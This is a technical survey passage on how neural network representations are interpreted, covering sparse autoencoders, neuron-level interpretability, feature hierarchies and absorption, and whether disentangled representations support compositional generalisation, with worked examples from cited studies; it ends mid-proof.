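Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's parts, but many seem to have several unrelated meanings. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) shows one neuron that responds to French text and another, called polysemantic, that responds to six unrelated phrases. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

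The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with five concepts in two neurons, and describes an Anthropic experiment in which a small network had to store 400 features in 30 neurons.

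Suppose that the five concepts have directions 72 degrees apart, like lines from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. If one concept is active, the activation vector's dot product is 1 with that concept's direction and at most 0.31 with any other. But if two concepts 144 degrees apart are active together, the dot products with their directions fall to 0.19, while the dot product with the direction between them, whose concept is absent, is 0.62. Each concept has the same direction in every context, but reading it with a dot product gives a result that depends on which other concepts are active. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

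An SAE tries to recover the features. It approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the feature's activation. On any one input, most activations are zero. Training reduces the approximation error while keeping few features active, either by penalising activation or by allowing only a fixed number of active features, such as 32.

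The dictionaries are too large for people to read. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*). A second language model therefore labels each feature after reading texts that activate it. Researchers score each label by having a model use it to predict the feature's activations on other texts.

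The SAE formula guarantees some contextual independence, because each feature has the same direction on every input. It also has no interaction terms, so an SAE can capture an interaction only by giving the combination its own feature. Both are properties of the SAE, not the model, so researchers still have to test whether a feature responds to the same thing and has the same effect in every context.

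### Features labelled "coffee"

Ronge and colleagues examined the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with more than 30,000 features for each of its 32 layers. One feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

Other features with similar labels behaved differently. These three come from layers 17 and 18:

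| Label | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | Responds to "coffee" even among nonsense words |
| "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | Responds to "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa" |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Responds after "cup of" or "drank", even to "poison", but not to "coffee" alone |

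The first feature comes closest to contextual independence. The second may be just as useful, since it seems to track whether coffee is the topic. The labels don't show this difference.

A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket". The feature may well be independent of context, because it responds to the same letters in unrelated words, but its label is wrong because it represents a piece of spelling rather than a concept.

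They also compared five coffee features within layer 18, using a list of ten words or phrases chosen to fit each label. In the scores they report, the feature with the matching label had the strongest response to its list in only two of the five cases. Two other features, in layers 6 and 19, had the same label as the "coffin" feature, but all three differed in their activation patterns and their effects on the output.

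Effects also varied with the strength of the intervention. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and only stronger amplification changed it to tennis.

These examples were selected, so they are not evidence of how often labels fail. But they show that a sensible label and a successful demonstration together do not establish what a feature represents across contexts.

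### Adding up the effects of features

The SAE formula adds features together, but later layers are nonlinear, so the features' effects on the output may not add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far they do:

1. Take the 16 most active features on a prompt.
2. Keep a random subset of them, and remove the contributions of the others from the activation vector.
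3. Let the model finish its calculation, and record a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as subject-verb agreement.
4. Repeat this for 384 subsets. Use 256 of them to estimate a separate effect for each feature, and test the sum of these effects on the other 128.

The first-order residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that the best sum of separate effects leaves unexplained. It is 0 if the effects add up perfectly. The second measure, the pairwise share, is the fraction of this residual that disappears after adding a term for every pair of features. If the residual falls from 10% to 4%, the pairwise share is 60%.

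An additive fit can leave a small residual even when two features interact strongly. Suppose that the behaviour scores 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 4 with both. The joint effect is twice the sum of the separate effects. But the best additive fit raises its estimate of each separate effect from 1 to 2, and is off by only 0.5 in each case. The squared error is 0.25 and the total variance is 2.25, so the residual is only 11% of the variance.

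Ma and colleagues found a positive first-order residual in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they tested, although many of the residuals were small. To test whether SAE features were any better than other ways of dividing up the same vectors, they compared them with random rotations, which mix the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that have the same total and span the same subspace.

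The SAE features had a lower first-order residual than the rotated ones in all 33 comparisons across models, behaviours and layers. In the main experiments, for example, the median residual for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B was 2.2% with SAE features and 12.0% with rotated ones. The rest of the network was the same in both cases, so the choice of directions matters. However, a rotated contribution can contain negative amounts of some features, so removing it may put the network into more unusual states, which could account for part of the difference.

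The residual was usually lower in late layers than in early ones, and the pairwise share was higher in all nine comparisons. But the residual of the rotated features also fell in eight of the nine, so part of the improvement comes from having fewer layers left to run.

Effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues added features to steer a model than when they removed features that were already active. They combined 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect on 1,400 difficult exam questions. Adding up the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. Including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%, but raised the number of effects a person has to understand from 16 to 136.

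All these fits except the one for steering apply to a single prompt. The single-prompt fits test whether a feature's effect depends on the other features active on that prompt, but they do not show that the effect is the same on a different prompt.

### The case for single neurons

SAEs would be less necessary if people could interpret neurons directly. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron's two poles are its positive and negative activations.) About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

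Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for many puzzling neurons. Some meanings that look unrelated have a common history. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also trained improved versions, over a 300-fold range of sizes, of InceptionV1, an image model that supplied early examples of polysemantic neurons. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smaller networks should have mixed unrelated concepts. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

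The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata warns that it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more detailed measurements for a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one computational role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAE features.

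The disagreement with earlier work comes partly from looking at a neuron's output instead of its input. A neuron in a transformer adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the representation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in the Anthropic paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron that responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

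This way of reading neurons has some practical value. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Selected neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Even when individual neurons are readable, a person may still have to read a great many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold.

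A neuron can also have one clear meaning without being a reusable part, like the red-square neuron in Olah's local code. The high scores for single neurons therefore support the claim that people can interpret them, but do not show that the network combines these neurons as context-independent parts.

### Category hierarchies and feature absorption

Features also differ in how general they are, as "animal" does from "dog". Park, Choe and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), propose that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is at right angles to the vector for the general one. For example:

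| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| Animal | (2, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (2, 1, 0) |
| Cat | (2, 0, 1) |

The step from animal to dog is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the "animal" direction, (2, 0, 0). Dogs and cats therefore have the same component along that direction, so the general concept is independent of context, here the kind of animal. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that language models seem to organise concepts hierarchically.

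Right angles can also appear without a meaningful hierarchy. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. If ten unrelated concepts have vectors of equal length that are exactly at right angles to one another, the difference between each vector and their average is also at right angles to that average. A convincing test therefore needs random groups of concepts for comparison.

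Even if a model has this geometry, an SAE may not show it. An SAE could represent a dog with two features, "animal" (2, 0, 0) and "what makes it a dog" (0, 1, 0), or with a single feature for the whole vector, (2, 1, 0). Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but the second uses only one active feature, so training for sparsity favours it. The "animal" feature then activates on other animals but not on dogs.

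Cao and colleagues give an example of feature absorption in which a feature for female names stops responding to "Lily" once the SAE has a separate feature for that name. A search for female names using the general feature would then miss "Lily", although the model's vector may still mark the name as female. In that case, the failure of contextual independence would lie in the SAE rather than in the model.

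The same pressure can produce a feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle". A larger SAE can also split one feature into several. Ronge and colleagues write that Anthropic found one San Francisco feature in an SAE with 1 million features, two in an SAE with 4 million and eleven in an SAE with 34 million. The number of San Francisco features therefore depends on the size of the SAE as well as on the model.

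### Building a hierarchy into the autoencoder

Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption by changing the training objective. In one version, the dictionary consists of nested groups of features, each containing the smaller ones, and every group has to reconstruct the input by itself. If "animal" is in the smallest group and "dog" is not, that group needs "animal" to represent a dog, so training favors keeping the general feature active.

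Researchers usually infer the hierarchy among a Matryoshka SAE's features from their activations, because the SAE does not specify it. They treat one feature as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. Cao and colleagues show how this can fail. One feature responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". By this criterion, its children included a feature for political words such as "Republican", because the time feature was weakly active on those words. Another feature was active on 20% of tokens, so it qualified as the parent of many others despite having no clear meaning.

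They therefore add a second condition, that the directions of both parent and child must point towards the child's concept. To estimate the concept's direction, they train a linear probe to detect when the child is active. The score for a pair is

score = min(c·child, c·parent)

where c is the probe's direction. It is high only if both features are well aligned with the concept. The political feature fails because the time feature's direction has little to do with politics.

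Tree SAE assigns most features a parent and allows a feature to be active only when its parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each successive level has to improve on the reconstruction from the levels above. During training, features that have stopped activating can move to a new parent.

Cao and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, an early language model. They counted a pair as hierarchical if parent and child were both among the five features best aligned with the probe. The results for SAEs with 24,000 features were:

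| Measure | Tree SAE compared with Matryoshka | Tree SAE compared with a standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical pairs | Many more | Many more |
| Absorption and splitting | About equal | Better |
| Merging concepts, as in "red triangle" | Slightly worse | Much better |
| Reconstruction | Better | Better |

Features with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly covered different cases. Tree SAE has an advantage on the first row because its design enforces one of the two conditions for a pair. But it also found more pairs when Cao and colleagues ignored its built-in tree and searched for parents in the usual way. Some of its pairs still failed the second condition, and it had more features that never activated than the other SAEs did.

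### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

A hierarchy can look convincing in a few examples and still be inconsistent. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose seven requirements, which they illustrate with tennis:

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand the feature "tennis" |
| Abstractness | "Tennis" is more general than "tennis racket" |
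| Similar siblings | All features under "tennis" have to do with tennis |
| Implication | If "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis" |
| Dominance | "Tennis" is usually at least as active as "tennis racket" |
| Refinement | When "tennis" is active, a more specific feature often is too |
| Correlation | "Tennis" is more active when its specific features are |

They tested six kinds of SAE on three image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and the one in Gemma 4. For five of the six, they inferred the hierarchy from how often features were active together. The other, H-SAE, has a fixed two-level hierarchy. The results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs, show how shallow most hierarchies were:

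| Kind of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE, with features in fixed groups | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |

The sixth kind, which picks features one at a time to explain what earlier ones have missed, produced no hierarchy for CLIP.

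The standard SAE did well on abstractness and similar siblings, although its training did not encourage a hierarchy. It did poorly on dominance, refinement and correlation. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity limits, which has to reconstruct the input first with few active features and then with more, did best overall. Its levels differed most clearly in generality between the first and second, and little after that.

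H-SAE met the implication requirement by design, but the hierarchy it enforced on activations did not produce a hierarchy of concepts. Its child features were generally no more specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning.

Grandien and colleagues also identify a softer form of absorption, in which a general feature stays active but tends to weaken when a specific one responds strongly. Matryoshka training reduced complete absorption but not this weakening. They suggest that SAEs may need to be less sparse, since a strict limit on active features penalises keeping both the general and the specific feature active.

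Their method for inferring the hierarchy relies on the criterion that Cao and colleagues criticise, so some of the links may be spurious. The hierarchies also consist of features from one stage of the network, so they can show that "tennis" is more general than "tennis racket", but not that the network computes one from the other, as hierarchical abstraction requires.

### Structure in the model and structure from the tool

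SAEs can produce plausible features even when there is little to find. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe evidence that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can yield convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that showed apparent responses to photographs of people when analyzed with standard statistics. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against a specific alternative.

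Ma and colleagues found that the trained network responded more simply to the SAE's directions than to randomly rotated ones, which is evidence that the SAE's directions are better than others in the same space. This does not rule out that an SAE fitted to an untrained network would have a similar advantage.

Comparing models and tools also helps show whether a result comes from the SAE or the model. Grandien and colleagues found that each kind of SAE had much the same strengths and weaknesses on all three encoders, which suggests that the weaknesses come mainly from how the SAEs are trained. One of their hierarchies, however, put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under a common "pool" feature. The images look very different, so this grouping probably came from CLIP, which was trained on captions as well as images.

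### A formal standard for explanations

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an explanation needs to describe the model and not just appeal to people. It separates a model's syntax, a diagram of its components and connections, from its semantics, the function that each component computes. In a compositional interpretation, the components' explanations combine along the diagram into an explanation of the whole model, and each one must agree with what its component computes.

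To test for agreement, one tries to rebuild each component from its explanation:

distance(actual function, rebuilt function) ≤ ε

The tolerance ε sets how large an error is acceptable. A feature labeled "references to coffee" might also respond to "coffin", but someone given only the label would build a replacement that ignores that word. The replacement would stay within the tolerance on recipes but exceed it on stories about funerals, so faithfulness depends on the inputs tested. A small tolerance for each component also does not guarantee a small error for the whole model, because later components can amplify earlier errors.

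Many explanations may be faithful enough, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the least complex. They measure complexity as the length of a description with three components:

complexity = connections + functions of the parts + relating the parts to human concepts

Dividing a component into simpler parts shortens the second term but lengthens the first. It can also lengthen the third if the new parts are harder to understand. If a division saves a net 1,000 bits across the first two terms but adds 1,500 bits to the third, the original description is better by their parsimony criterion. Allowing a larger error may permit a shorter explanation, so they fix the error tolerance before minimising complexity.

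The third term is hard to measure, because it depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using a code that gives short descriptions to structures that people tend to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Such a code favours hierarchy before anyone has looked at the model, much as an SAE's training favours sparsity. The tolerance limits this bias, because a short hierarchical description of a model without hierarchical structure will be too inaccurate to qualify.

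## Whether factorised representations lead to compositional generalisation

Reusable parts can help people interpret a network even if it never receives a new combination, but they may not help the network generalise. The alignment score and the tree score both tend to rise with accuracy on new combinations, but many things change together during training, so this correlation doesn't show that reusable parts cause the improvement. Disentanglement research examines this more directly. Researchers train networks to separate the factors of an image, or supply factors that are already separate, and then test the networks on combinations left out of the training data.

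### The β-VAE

Much of this research builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers called latents, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. For each latent, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added a single adjustable number, β, to the training objective. Written as a loss to minimise, it is

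loss = reconstruction error + β × (sum over latents of the KL divergence)

The KL divergence measures how far a latent's distribution is from a standard normal one. For one latent it equals

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The divergence is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, but then the latent carries no information. If the encoder places an image precisely, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is about 3.8. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A higher β penalises the divergence more heavily, so the encoder has to use its latents sparingly.

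Higgins and colleagues expected this pressure to separate the factors. The latents are independent under the standard normal distribution, so if the images vary in several independent ways, an efficient code should use a separate latent for each. The method needs no labels. On photographs of faces, a β-VAE learned separate latents for head direction, emotion and hair style, whereas an ordinary VAE mixed head direction with emotion, glasses and gender. The β-VAE's reconstructions were blurrier, because a tight code loses fine detail.

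They hoped that what a network learned about one factor would carry over to new settings of the others. A forerunner of the paper, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), argued that a model that understands the structure of its data should be able to recombine factor values it has learned. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported early support for this idea. A disentangled model trained without certain handwritten digits, such as thick 7s and narrow 0s, could still reconstruct them. But the study did not test less disentangled models, which might have done just as well.

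### Tests with held-out combinations

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, made that comparison. One of their datasets, dSprites, shows a single shape that varies in type, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. They ran three tests of increasing difficulty:

- **Recombination to element.** They divided each factor into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations, and removed one of them: ellipses of certain sizes and rotations in one corner.
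- **Recombination to range.** They removed every square on the right half of the image, whatever its size, rotation or height. The networks still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- **Extrapolation.** They removed everything on the right half. This tests new values of a factor, not new combinations.

They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs with β = 8 and 12, and FactorVAEs, which penalise dependence between latents in another way. All the models could reconstruct the single missing combination, but none could handle the missing range or extrapolate. The degree of disentanglement did not affect which tests the models passed, but it did affect how they failed. Given a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Results were similar on 3D Shapes, a dataset of coloured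 objects in coloured rooms.

None of these networks was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true values of the factors. The decoder still failed to generate the combinations missing from training. Montero and colleagues suggest that the networks handled the easiest test because the missing images closely resembled training images, not because the networks recombined factors.

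When the researchers in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* supplied the factors directly, any failure had to come from the decoder. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested whether encoders also fail. They trained networks to copy one property from one image to another, a task that encourages separate latents. The models they examined typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95 out of 1. The held-out combinations included squares on the right and, in 3D Shapes, pill-shaped objects in half of the colours. The encoders misplaced these images in latent space, where they overlapped with familiar combinations. A network can therefore factorise the combinations in its training data well but fail to do so for new ones. The 2023 dissertation *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* likewise found that encoders were typically unreliable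 outside the training distribution, regardless of disentanglement.

The outcome can depend on the decoder's design. The decoder in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) receives the coordinates of every pixel along with the latents. When the model was trained on images of a circle that appeared anywhere except in the middle, its code for position continued in a nearly straight line through the gap. With a conventional decoder, the code was highly entangled. However, these images varied only in position, while the failures that Montero and colleagues describe usually involve getting the shape wrong.

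Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested whether a simple classifier could read the factors of new combinations, without asking the network to draw anything:

1. Put a random 10% of the possible combinations in the training set and the rest in the test set.
2. Train an autoencoder on the training images without labels, then freeze it.
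3. Train linear models to read each factor from the frozen representation, using only 500 labelled images.
4. Test these linear models on the other 90% of combinations.

Raising β made the results worse, and the best value was usually zero, which removes the pressure towards disentanglement. Four standard disentanglement scores did not correlate positively with accuracy on new combinations. The layers just before or after the latents often gave better results than the latents. The most reliable networks passed the image through a sequence of discrete symbols, as in the communication games that Andreas studied.

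This test is easier in one respect than one where a whole range is missing from the training set. A typical held-out image in dSprites has 78 others that differ from it in only one factor, and about eight of them are in the training set, so the network can rely on similar images in every direction. The effect of β is also ambiguous, because a higher β both encourages separate factors and restricts how much information the latents carry.

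### Giving each factor more room

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, replied that the problem lay in giving each factor a single number. They changed three methods so that each factor could have a vector instead, and made a single-number version of a fourth, the transformer VCT, which already used vectors. They then compared the two versions of each method on the test of Xu and colleagues. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise dependence between latents, while the structural autoencoder and VCT rely more on their architecture. These are the results on 3D Shapes, where the disentanglement score (called DCI) is high if each latent carries only one factor:

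| Method | Disentanglement, numbers | Disentanglement, vectors | Accuracy, numbers | Accuracy, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 39% | 96% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 47% | 98% |
| Structural autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.63 | 90% | 98% |
| VCT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 58% | 80% |

Accuracy on new combinations was higher with vectors for every method, but disentanglement was lower for three of the four, so better separation cannot explain the gains. A plain autoencoder, which is not trained to separate factors, also improved when it had more latents. The most likely explanation is that the vectors carry more information. This fits the finding that a high β, which restricts information, does harm. Repeating each latent several times had no effect, because the copies add no information.

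Disentanglement may still play some role. Among networks trained with the same vector method but different random seeds, the more disentangled ones classified new combinations more accurately. This relationship did not hold for factors with many values, such as the viewing angle, which the linear models had to estimate as a number.

Yang, Wang and colleagues also ran a control experiment that helps explain why disentanglement scores predict so little. They made artificial codes directly from the true factor values and damaged them in two ways. Mixing multiplied the code by a random invertible matrix, so that every latent depended on every factor. Shifting rescaled and moved the code differently for the training and test combinations.

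| Artificial code | Disentanglement | Accuracy on new combinations | R² on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 0.99 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 0.18 | 100% | 0.99 |
| Shifted | 0.99 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Mixed and shifted | 0.20 | 45% | 0.00 |

R² is the share of variation that the linear models' estimates explain. Mixing ruins the disentanglement score but not the generalisation, because each factor still has a constant direction, as in layout A after a rotation. Shifting has the opposite effect, because each latent still carries one factor but the code for a given value changes in new combinations. The score measures whether factors line up with single units, whereas a linear readout needs their code to stay the same. The misplaced images in *Lost in Latent Space* are a naturally occurring case of shifting.

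### What a readout does with separate factors

A network can also represent a new combination perfectly and still use that representation badly. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analyse this in a kernel model, where the representation is fixed and training adjusts only the output weights, starting from zero. The model's behaviour depends only on the kernel, a table of how similar the inputs' representations are to each other. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red square is as similar to a red circle as to a blue square.

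They prove that such a model adds up one value for each component of the input and one for each combination of components that it saw in training. For a familiar red square, the output is

value(red) + value(square) + value(red and square together)

If blue circles were absent from training, there is no value for that pair, so the output is only value(blue) + value(circle).

Suppose that the correct outputs are 11 for a red square, 21 for a red circle and 13 for a blue square. If the model gives no weight to whole combinations, its output for a blue circle is

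21 + 13 − 11 = 23

If the task is additive, with red worth 1, blue 3, square 10 and circle 20, the output for a blue circle can be found by adding the outputs for a red circle and a blue square and subtracting the output for a red square, which gives 21 + 13 − 11 = 23. This fails in an exclusive-or task, where the correct output is 0 for red squares and blue circles and 1 for red circles and blue squares. The same calculation gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 for the blue circle, although the correct output is 0. The representation is equally well factorised in both cases, but the exclusive-or output is not a sum of separate contributions from colour and shape.

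Three examples cannot show which kind of task it is, so 2 is not an unreasonable guess. The failure on another of their tasks is harder to justify. In that task, a model learns which pairs of items belong to the same group. After learning that A matches B and B matches C, it cannot infer that A matches C, because no sum of a value for A and a value for C can represent matching in general. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also identifies interacting factors as the hard case and describes the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as still unclear.

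Lippl and Stachenfeld identify two ways to fail even when a sum of this kind would give the right answer. They call one of them a memorisation leak. Most networks have some units that respond to whole combinations, and training spreads the credit for a correct answer across all the active units. Let s be the strength with which the representation marks each component and c the strength with which it marks the pair, scaled so that 2s + c = 1. If the task is to add two numbers that average zero, and each held-out number appeared in p training pairs with each position's reference numbers, the model's answers on new pairs are too small by the factor

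m = ps / (ps + c)

For example, suppose the numbers run from −4 to 4 and training includes only pairs containing a 0, so p = 1. With s = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the model attributes two thirds of the value of 4 + 0 to the number 4 and the rest to the pair. The pair's share does not carry over to new combinations, so m is ⅔ and the model outputs about 4.7 for 4 + 3. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89, but m reaches 1 only if the representation does not mark pairs at all. For the same reason, any weight on whole combinations would generally move the blue circle's output away from 23.

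The other failure is a shortcut bias. Their example has two features and a context that determines which feature gives the answer:

| Feature 1 indicates | Feature 2 indicates | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A |
| B | B | B | B |
| A | B | A | B |
| B | A (held out) | B | A |

In the three rows used for training, answering A in context 1 and B in context 2 is right two thirds of the time. A model can adopt this shortcut and memorise the exceptions, but the shortcut is always wrong in the held-out row. The kernel models got either 100% or 0% of the held-out cases right, depending on how strongly the representation marked single components, pairs and triples. When fewer combinations were held out, the shortcut worked less well in training and many more of the models generalised. Small differences in architecture or data can therefore reverse the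 result, and Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest this is one reason studies of disentanglement disagree.

Most networks also change their representations during training, so the theory may not apply to them. To test this, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on pairs of images that stood for numbers. On new pairs, the networks' sums were too small but still roughly proportional to the correct answers. The sums improved when training covered more pairs. In the convolutional networks, they also improved when the two images were further apart, which made the representation respond less to specific pairs. On the context task, the networks did worse than chance when the whole last row was missing and better than chance in the easier versions. The theory predicts the direction of deep networks' errors well, but not their exact size.

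### Later layers that mix the factors again

A decoder needs several layers to turn separate factors into an image, and any of them can undo the separation. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces this loss of separation in a very simple task. A network receives the coordinates x and y in separate units and has to draw a soft round spot there. The training data include every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in a large central square or, in some experiments, in one corner.

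When asked for a spot in the missing region, the networks typically drew several spots in the wrong places. Liang and colleagues found that the output was close to a superposition of remembered training images, some with the right x and others with the right y. They also measured how close to perpendicular the shifts in each layer's vector were when x and y were each changed slightly. The two directions were separate at the input but became less so in successive layers. This probably explains why Montero and colleagues' decoder failed with perfect inputs.

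One remedy was to make the network represent each coordinate as an image before combining them. Liang and colleagues gave every value of x and every value of y its own grid, the same size as the output, and added penalties that pushed these grids towards simple patterns. The grids developed into stripes, and errors in the missing region fell sharply. The grids did not help without the penalties.

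The other remedy changed only the training data. Liang and colleagues added images of a single vertical stripe for each x and a single horizontal stripe for each y. A network trained on nothing but stripes drew a cross when given both coordinates, including in the missing region, so it had learned to add. Drawing a spot also requires keeping only the place where the stripes meet:

brightness of spot at (i, j) = vertical stripe at i × horizontal stripe at j

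A few example spots from outside the missing region were enough to teach this step. For an image N pixels wide, the training data needed grew in proportion to N with stripes and to about N³ with spots alone.

Both remedies give the network separate factors in the same form as its output. Liang and colleagues do not claim that these remedies will work everywhere. A spot has two known coordinates, and each is easy to draw by itself as a stripe. The equivalent of a stripe is less obvious for the style of a chair or the mood of a face.

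### Coverage of the combinations

Stripes help because they change the content of the training data, not the amount. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the effects of content and amount for image classifiers. In their experiments, two factors have n values each, and the training data include only k combinations for each value. With n = 10 and k = 2, for instance, the network sees 20 of the 100 combinations. Other properties, such as position and background, vary freely, so they can add images without adding combinations.

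Accuracy on new combinations improved when the training data covered more values and more combinations, but not when it only added images of the same combinations. The representations changed along with accuracy. With little diversity in the data, the networks relied on accidental cues. With moderate diversity, they could distinguish the values but did not represent them additively. The vector for a combination came close to a sum of one vector per value only when diversity was high. Similarly, Qin and colleagues' language networks needed many different sentence structures before they reliably applied the hierarchical rule to new ones.

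Uselis and colleagues prove that once a representation is exactly additive, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation. This is because adding and subtracting the vectors for familiar combinations gives the vectors for the rest, much as three coloured shapes determined the fourth in the earlier calculation. In the example with 100 combinations, the 20 familiar ones determine the other 80, as long as the familiar ones link all the values together. However, a network may need to see far more combinations before it develops such a representation.

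These experiments favoured the networks. The researchers even chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the held-out combinations. The successes may therefore overstate how well the networks generalise, so the failures are more informative. Large datasets do not automatically solve the problem. LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of plausible combinations such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple". Pretrained CLIP and DINO models did better than chance on new combinations, but far from perfectly.

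The degree of disentanglement may matter less when the training set is rich enough. Montero and colleagues cite work by Chaabouni and colleagues on invented languages, in which both entangled and disentangled codes generalised under this condition.

### The case for necessity

The result about two combinations per value begins with an additive representation and derives generalisation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue in the other direction. They consider a fixed encoder whose factors are read by linear probes, and ask what its vectors must be like if the probes generalise from any suitable training set. They impose three conditions:

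- **Divisibility:** the space has a region for every combination of values.
- **Transferability:** probes trained on any of the permitted sets of combinations classify all combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** probes trained on different permitted sets give every input exactly the same probabilities.

For factors with two values each, and probes trained by gradient descent with the usual loss, they prove that the vectors must be sums of one contribution per factor, and that the contributions of different factors must be at right angles. With k factors there are 2ᵏ combinations, and the theorem covers two choices of permitted training sets. In the first, a training set contains any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half. In the second, it contains only k + 1: one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor.

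The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a simplified version for colour and shape:

1. Given enough training, gradient descent turns a probe towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. If a colour probe learns from one red and one blue square, that boundary crosses the line between them halfway, at a right angle.
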